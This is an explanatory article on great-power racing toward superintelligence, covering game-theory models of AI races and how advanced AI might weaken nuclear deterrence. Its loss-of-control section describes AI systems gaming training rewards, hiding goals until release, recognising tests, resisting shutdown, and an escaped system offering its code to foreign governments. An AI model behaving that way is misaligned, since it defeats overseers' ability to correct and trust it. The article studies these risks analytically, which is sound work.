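# Great-power conflict over superintelligence and the risk of self-destruction

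## How a race to superintelligence could end in catastrophe

Great powers could come into conflict over superintelligence if the United States, China or another nuclear power came to believe that very advanced AI would decide who dominates the world. Writers on the subject fear that a state falling behind would attack to stop the leader, that a crisis would escalate into a nuclear war nobody intended, or that the winner would build a system nobody could control. Analysts disagree about whether such a race has begun.

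### Why being first might matter so much

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

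The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make rapid progress by improving AI systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at a hundred times human pace. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. Sceptics answer that returns may diminish, and that new ideas still have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they change anything.

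A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his standard as "complete world domination". The argument that superintelligence would meet that standard starts with the supply of scientific labour. A state that owns an AI scientist can run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to invent weapons.

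Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner reasons that a much shorter lead could be enough because AI might compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed opponent.

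The Gulf War does not support that last claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the jump in military capability would have to be very sudden, or rivals would keep pace or step in before it was complete. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. An AI at capability level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have no decisive edge over one at level 29, and a rival that stole the finished model would close the gap immediately. Leaders could misjudge any of this in either direction and still act on what they believe.

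### Deterrence and the reasons to strike first

The countries likely to race for superintelligence have nuclear weapons, and peace between them rests partly on nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major American city to do it.

A large nuclear arsenal is not enough to deter an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out that one outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground. A state therefore needs what strategists call second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A missile submarine hidden at sea provides it even if every base at home has been destroyed.

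States that want only to be safe can still come to fear each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. For example, one government builds a missile shield to protect its cities, and its rival builds more missiles because it is no longer sure it could retaliate. Reassurance is harder when there is also a commitment problem, which means that a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its future strength. Washington could promise never to use superintelligence against Beijing, but Beijing could not enforce that promise once Washington had superintelligence.

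A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. A government launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the enemy is about to strike. Writers on AI often blur the two. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on an unfinished American superintelligence project "preemptive", though its purpose would be preventive. Better warning systems can reassure a government that fears an imminent attack, but not one that fears being weaker than its rival in five years.

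### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a state racing to build superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of the AI.

At most one state can win the race, and it may not be the one that set the pace. A government that talks loudly about winning may also draw in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is determined to build superintelligence, but they think American talk of a race could push it into one.

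The paper describes several routes to war. Military AI cuts the time leaders have to decide in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could look at the same balance and each conclude that it would win. A government that saw its rival's AI entering an intelligence explosion might prefer some risk of nuclear war to permanent inferiority, much as Washington accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. The paper also gives reasons for doubt. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research.

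Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and humans can no longer correct or stop them. It could begin with ordinary training, in which developers reward a system for behaviour they want. The reward is only a stand-in for their real aim, and capable systems often find ways to collect it without serving that aim. A system that behaves well in training could also have any of many different goals, some of which might show only after release. Tests may miss these goals, because today's leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligence would not need malice to be dangerous. Stephen Hawking compared it to an engineer who floods an anthill while building a dam.

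How likely this is remains disputed, and Rendall and colleagues do not claim to settle the question. They argue that a race makes it more likely by drawing time and researchers away from safety and by encouraging secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

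### How the dangers feed one another

Fear of being overtaken can lead a country to risk losing control of its own superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders put that risk at 10 per cent. The leaders also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build a superintelligence, which would end in either Chinese domination or loss of control. If they consider these outcomes equally bad, they will build one despite the 10 per cent chance of threatening human survival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum emphasise a factor this calculation leaves out, which is that American racing may change what China does.

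Hendrycks and colleagues see the same temptation in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast it with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set when scientists feared the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He considered a risk of three in a million acceptable.

The risk of losing control in turn gives rivals a reason to attack. The leader's project threatens them whether it keeps control of its AI or loses it, so they can decide that the project has to stop without predicting which will happen. An escaped system might also exploit the rivalry. Rendall and colleagues cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its source code to foreign governments and offer to help them achieve world domination.

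Katzke and Futerman identify three ways the country leading the race might avoid being attacked. Its rivals might not grasp the implications of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which they think is unlikely given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win themselves, which requires a very close race. On this argument, a race that close makes war less likely but raises the risk of losing control of the superintelligence, because nobody has time to spare for safety.

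Aschenbrenner sees these dangers but draws the opposite conclusion. He writes that the United States would have no margin for safety with a two-month lead, but that with a two-year lead it could slow down at the critical moment, use part of the lead to make AI controllable, and then offer its rivals a settlement. He considers an early treaty fanciful because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes both that China would not attack while the lead grew and that Washington would use the lead for safety. The first assumption looks weaker, because a longer lead would give China more to fear from waiting even as it gave the United States more time for caution.

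Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put safety research first, working with other states where possible but acting alone if necessary, and to stop provoking a contest. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

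### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it threatens at least 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. A large nuclear war could meet that threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. A war would be existential only if it killed everyone or left survivors permanently unable to rebuild, and that claim needs its own evidence. Loss of control could kill relatively few people and still be existential if humans never regained the power to decide their own future.

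Domination by a rival state is harder to classify. It falls outside the definition as it stands, though Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that never ends because its robot police never rebel. National strategy tends to blur the difference between domination and extinction. In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state that cares only about its own survival treats domination by China as being as bad as the end of humanity, because it loses everything in both cases. But the two outcomes are very different for people in Brazil or Nigeria, who have no say in the decision.

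### From Bostrom to the debate of 2026

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that a thinking machine would soon surpass its makers, and the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom took up the strategic question of whether the first project to build superintelligence could take over the world.

Many early readers of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage had a company or a laboratory in mind. In an online discussion of the chapter led by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a billion-dollar project smaller than the world's militaries. He saw little reason to think AI would be exceptional unless its abilities jumped very fast. Participants also argued over Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with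 a few hundred men. Some objected that disease and large numbers of local allies were major reasons for their success. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Spanish conquest to illustrate what sole possession of superintelligence might mean, without mentioning disease or local allies.

By 2024 the argument was about states, which already had armies and a large share of the world economy, so Christiano's objection about size was much weaker. In November of that year, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman answered in December that the same assumptions that motivate such a race also make it dangerous. In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which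 states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

In May 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* modelled a frontrunner and a laggard who both race when the fear of being overtaken outweighs the fear of catastrophe. Rendall and two colleagues then presented the case in a paper for scholars of international relations, who had written mostly about narrower military uses of AI. Two of the three had also written *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between their two papers is weaker evidence than it might seem.

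### What kinds of evidence there are

No race to superintelligence has run to its end, so all the evidence about one is indirect. Game theory can be used to identify the beliefs and payoffs that would make racing rational, but not whether real leaders hold them. Strategic and technical analysis can test whether AI could find hidden submarines, and whether a state that is falling behind would gain anything by attacking. Nuclear history shows how real leaders acted under pressure, but nuclear weapons had no goals of their own, as a superintelligence might. Simulated crises put human players or AI models into situations that have never occurred, but the players know that nobody will die. Spending, chip exports and official statements are evidence of what Washington and Beijing are doing now. Forecasts and damage estimates express judgements about likelihood and harm as numbers that can be compared,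 but a forecaster's record on resolved questions is only a rough guide to how far to trust their other forecasts.

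## Game-theory models of the race

A game-theory model reduces a race to a few players, the choices open to each, and a number for how much each player values every outcome. The modeller then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone. Models of an AI race differ most over what happens if both sides hold back. In some, AGI arrives anyway, and in others nobody builds it or one side builds it safely. Whether restraint can last depends heavily on which of these outcomes the modeller assumes.

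### How rivalry lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) was the first paper to model the problem formally. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has therefore run a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

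Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's safe win depends on enmity, which ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter enemies start at full safety with μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk, but only in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain is worth 0.01 and the added risk offsets only 0.005 of it, so both teams cut. As safety falls, winning is worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster, and the teams stop cutting at a safety level of 0.5. In general, they stop at μ/(ne), where n is the number of teams and e is enmity. The two teams now face a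 50 per cent risk of disaster, although at full safety they would have had the same even chance of winning and no risk. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2. If the two teams were half as hostile, neither would cut safety at all.

Knowing more about rivals can raise the danger. With two bitter enemies and μ = 2, which makes skill count for more, the risk of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. Teams that know only their own capability take fewer precautions when it is low. When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. The runner-up gets nothing from losing to a bitter enemy, so it would abandon every precaution if that would win the race. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, at which point a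 rival with no precautions could at best draw level.

Secrecy can also increase the risk. With half the enmity and μ = 1, the formulas give a risk of 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when all teams know one another's capabilities. Governments usually know more about their own programmes than about their rivals', so greater openness could help or hurt them.

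In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score also wins every time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races between states and varies how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead raises that chance more.

The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues apply to AI, describes enmity at the top of this scale. People who used it would sooner risk nuclear war than live under communism. At an enmity of 1, a team values a safe loss no more than a disaster, so it should prefer even a 1 per cent chance of a safe win to a certain safe loss, even if the other 99 per cent of cases end in disaster. Someone who took the slogan literally would go further and prefer a disaster to the rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues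 leave such people out of their model.

### Two countries choosing how fast to go

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models a race between governments rather than teams. Two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of the two is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives, which accounts for misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

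Consider Beijing's decision. If Washington stays at baseline, Beijing can expect 0.5A + 0.5B by doing the same and (1 − x)A + xB − c by accelerating. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the increase in Beijing's chance of being first, multiplied by the value of being first. If Washington accelerates, both countries will lose c whatever Beijing does, so c drops out of the comparison and Beijing does better by accelerating too.

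When the inequality holds, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate. Each then ends up with 0.5A + 0.5B − c, which is c less than if both had stayed at baseline.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the threshold is 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a shared cost on each side of that threshold.

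| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating gives a country 70 instead of 60 if its rival is cautious, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival accelerates. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were cautious.

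With a cost of 30, a country that trusts its rival to stay at baseline should stay there too, because it gets 60 by staying and 50 by accelerating. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is the race, since a country that expects its rival to accelerate still gets 30 by accelerating and only 10 by staying at baseline. Game theorists call this a coordination game. With these numbers, a government should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. A higher cost of catastrophe therefore removes the incentive to accelerate against a rival that can be trusted to hold back, but it doesn't give either side a reason to trust the other.

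### What repeated play changes

Real governments can revise their plans every year and respond to what the other side did. This would not prevent a race if both knew exactly how many rounds remained. Both would accelerate in the last round because neither could be punished later. Expecting this, both would also accelerate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round, after which the game ends. Suppose the shared cost is 10, as in the dilemma above, and leave aside any profits along the way. The two countries agree to stay at baseline, and each will accelerate permanently if the other does. A country that keeps the agreement can expect 60. One that breaks it gets 70 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it does not, because its rival then joins the race. If the chance of arrival is 10 per cent,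 cheating is worth 52 on average and the agreement holds. If the chance is 80 per cent, cheating is worth 66 and the agreement collapses. At 50 per cent, cheating and keeping the agreement are worth the same.

Restraint is therefore easiest while AGI is far off. The fixed chance of arrival is a simplification. If the chance rises as the technology matures, an agreement would come under the most strain shortly before AGI arrives, and a government that foresaw this might break it early. Countries also have more reason to keep to careful development if it earns more each year before AGI arrives than rushed development does, and more reason to cheat if it earns less.

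Retaliation also requires each country to notice when the other speeds up, so the threat is only as effective as the means of checking compliance.

### When a shared catastrophe restrains the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large shared danger would not stop two countries once a race is under way. In the model, each country can deploy an AGI that has a probability π of being safe. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe. If it is not, both countries suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the leader can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so each country prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

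For example, suppose the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the entry cost is 10 and the loss from a catastrophe is 200. A country will deploy for any prize above 12.5, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". Doubling the loss to 400 raises the upper threshold to 112.5 but does not change the lower one.

The problem gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government believes its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 200, going first instead of the rival reduces the expected loss by 20, which is twice the entry cost. The government would therefore deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Greater fear of catastrophe would give it a stronger reason to deploy first, which speeds up the race.

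Tan's result depends on assuming that if one country waits, the other deploys just as dangerously, so the shared harm cancels out of each country's decision. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the same happens when the rival is already accelerating. The shared harm can restrain a country only while its rival is still holding back, which is why they find room for cooperation before a race and Tan finds none during one.

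*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes more hopefully that if both sides stop, nobody builds superintelligence and nothing changes. A side that builds alone then risks doom for a chance of victory. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the gamble stops being worthwhile at a 10 per cent chance of doom. If doom is 99 times as bad, it stops at 1 per cent. The harm of losing to the rival does not affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped cannot win. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together but each will chase rabbits if he doubts the other. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call the situation a trust dilemma.

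A reader of the essay objected that victory might be at least as good as doom would be bad. For instance, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see victory as a way to escape their own death. If the gain from victory equals the loss from doom, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Nobody has measured how Xi Jinping or Donald Trump would weigh the two outcomes, so the essay's 10 per cent only illustrates the method.

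*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but sabotage is each country's better choice regardless of what the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come with an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which can support restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after including the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and concludes that these risks could make cooperation possible but does not predict it.

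*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and six colleagues, makes the most detailed case for restraint. In its model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. A winner that paused cannot cause a catastrophe, while a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing one, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C. A catastrophe can therefore be much worse than any defeat, whereas Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at zero and make a rival's victory at most as bad.

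Consider two equal rivals with moderate uncertainty about what it takes to succeed (0.2 on the paper's scale). A country that races against one that pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 68 per cent. The paper's formulas then give three outcomes:

- If C is below about 0.76, both countries race.
- If C is between 0.76 and 2.16, each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it does not.
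- If C is above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does.

When the uncertainty is halved, racing while the rival pauses raises the chance of winning to 82 per cent. Cutting corners improves the odds more than before, and the two thresholds rise to 1.59 and 8.86. Governments may therefore find it harder to stop as they become more confident about how to build superintelligence.

Much of this depends on how the paper models a pause. In its formulas, if both countries pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. That is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to the prohibition campaigners want. If no amount of care could make superintelligence safe, pausing would mean giving up the prize, and the calculation would be closer to the one in the LessWrong essay.

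Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and the founding of government safety institutes. None of it shows how much risk Washington or Beijing would accept to win the race.

### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a long American lead would leave room for caution and a tight race would not. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument when capabilities are public. In the model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. Against a bitter enemy (an enmity of 1), a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 1 allows every precaution.

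The results are more mixed in the model of Roussel and colleagues. When the cost of catastrophe is set at 1 and uncertainty at 0.2, two equal rivals can keep a mutual pause. A lead of 0.2 gives one of them a 73 per cent chance of winning if both pause. This frontrunner pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 27 to 44 per cent. Since 15 per cent of the laggard's wins would end in catastrophe, the overall risk is about 7 per cent. If the lead is 0.6, the laggard still races but wins less than 10 per cent of the time, and the overall risk falls to about 1.4 per cent.

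On these numbers, a large lead is much safer than a tied race, which carries the full 15 per cent risk. A large lead is still more dangerous than a pause that two equal rivals keep, and a modest lead is enough to make the rival that is behind break such a pause.

In their preliminary paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which both sides learn over time, so the laggard may catch up. They find that a laggard gives up if it is far behind or could live with its rival's victory. The danger comes from a hostile laggard close enough to win by cutting corners, whose recklessness may push the leader into taking more risk as well. In that case, the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up. They compare this to a footrace in which runners who are level have little reason to cheat and those far behind accept defeat, but a runner slightly behind can win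 only by leaving the course.

Aschenbrenner's plan therefore needs a lead long enough that China cannot catch up, and it is hard to know in advance how long that is. The models of Armstrong and Roussel start with one side ahead, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to create a lead, which means racing first. Neither model lets the trailing side attack, although the commitment problem could give it a reason to.

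In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

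The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, which fits both halves of the argument about leads. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

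The experiment casts some doubt on models in which the size of the catastrophe alone determines the outcome. However, the setback in the experiment hit only the player who had taken the risk, and no player could ruin both sides.

### Winners, beliefs and governments

All these models give a large prize to a single winner, and their results change quickly if the loser also does well. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, raising the loser's payoff from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 20 to 5. That is less than the shared cost, so the prisoner's dilemma disappears and mutual restraint becomes possible. In Tan's model, no prize is large enough to start a race if the follower receives half of it. Abraham and colleagues point out that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, Beijing may fear coming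 second less than Washington supposes.

In the RAND model, both governments also have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Suppose instead that one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other at 30, and that each knows what the other believes. The first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it accelerates too because it expects a race. One government that dismisses the danger is enough to start the race, so persuading only Washington or only Beijing would not prevent it.

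Treating a country as a single player hides the competition inside it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. An American lead over China would not ease this pressure between American companies. A president who has to face voters within four years may also want results sooner than the country's long-term interest would suggest.

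The same study found that a company that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down too. In the RAND model of two countries, this works only when the shared loss is above the threshold. If a country visibly binds itself to the baseline pace, a shared loss of 30 gives its rival good reason to do the same, but when the loss is only 10, the rival can take advantage by accelerating, for a payoff of 70.

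## Whether advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

How much a state would gain by winning a race to superintelligence depends on whether the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that this matters more than who builds AGI first. The winner will not rule the world if the loser can still retaliate. But if the loser can't, the race is dangerous whoever wins, because governments will take great risks to keep their arsenals usable.

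North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its small nuclear arsenal means no great power can safely invade it. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A poor state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a rich one. AI would change this if it enabled the rich state to disarm the poor one, but not if it only brought faster economic growth or better drones.

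*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists several things an attacker must do at once to disarm a nuclear power. The attacker must keep its victim from launching on warning, that is, from firing before the incoming warheads land. It must destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, or stop whatever missiles are left. Its leaders must also overcome their own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Silos are the easiest targets, since they cannot move and attackers already know where they are.

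### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar and almost every other electromagnetic signal, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. Shipping is also making the oceans noisier while submarines are getting quieter. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026 that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

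AI could help find submarines by combining clues too faint to be useful alone, such as engine noise, the magnetic disturbance around a steel hull and the slight wake on the surface. Pimpale proposes a large constellation of radar satellites to look for wakes, and other satellites that use laser pulses to detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Both would provide only glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow each submarine once it was found. Winter-Levy doubts that this would work across whole oceans. Most such drones have little endurance, and some of the sensors would have to sit in waters where a rival could sabotage them.

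Countries can also use technology to hide their submarines. They can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or, as an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests, send out drones that imitate one. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines close to home, where their own sensors can help protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

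Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting, and move at night or under cloud. AI looks better suited to finding these. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are pictures to train AI on. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, so neither would hide the trucks from them.

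If a truck can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour, then ten minutes after the attacker last saw it, it could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. After half an hour, the area is more than 2,800 square kilometres. Most public models of such an attack assume that the attacker would blanket the area with nuclear warheads, which are in limited supply. More frequent sightings would therefore let it use far fewer warheads. But doubling the truck's speed quadruples the area, and Lalwani points out that the defender can also build decoys, cover roads with netting or, in a crisis, shoot down satellites. Most of these measures don't need advanced AI, so a state could use them even if it fell far behind in the AI race.

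### Missile defence that does not leak

An attacker would not need to find all of its enemy's missiles if it could shoot down those that survived its first strike. Its defences would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Winter-Levy says the United States may spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

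AI could help missile defences by predicting trajectories, helping to pick out decoys and designing lighter interceptors. But to recognise decoys, it would need reliable data on what they look like, and a rival can hide them or stage misleading tests. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors, which puts the defender at an economic disadvantage.

Pimpale thinks AI could reverse that economic problem. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage, and a leading state could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

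The evidence for such a large fall in price is weak. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, which devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent to overheads. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects further savings on components and on the office work involved in manufacturing, and forecasts a tenfold fall overall by the mid-2030s. In the example, that would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, which only matches the price of the missile.

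Even perfect missile defence would not stop weapons that arrive by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs, and notes that Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia before using them against airfields. A superintelligence might be able to catch the smugglers, but it would have to catch all of them to remove the threat.

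### Cyberattack on nuclear command

A state could also stop its rival from ordering a launch, without destroying any weapons. The United States relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, to detect attacks and carry the president's orders. An intruder might blind the warning sensors or block the orders long enough for incoming missiles to hit their targets. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess from outside.

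Much of the nuclear system is out of hackers' reach. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons are not on a network and that the basic technology is old enough to work with very little computing. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would survive a direct nuclear hit. Fearon recommends stricter isolation from outside networks (air gaps) and radio messages protected by both strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The printed codes look especially useful after Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet.

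An attacker would also struggle to know whether its malware worked. Testing it on the real network could look like the start of a war, and a simulation would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. The attacker would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, which would increase the risk of discovery. The damage might also be temporary, so a physical attack would have to follow quickly.

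Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation either. Britain's nuclear-armed submarines each carry a sealed letter with the prime minister's instructions in case the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if an attack had cut off the leadership.

### How many warheads would get through

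Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed just one submarine could leave 200 warheads intact. If the attacker's defences stopped 95 per cent of them, ten would still get through.

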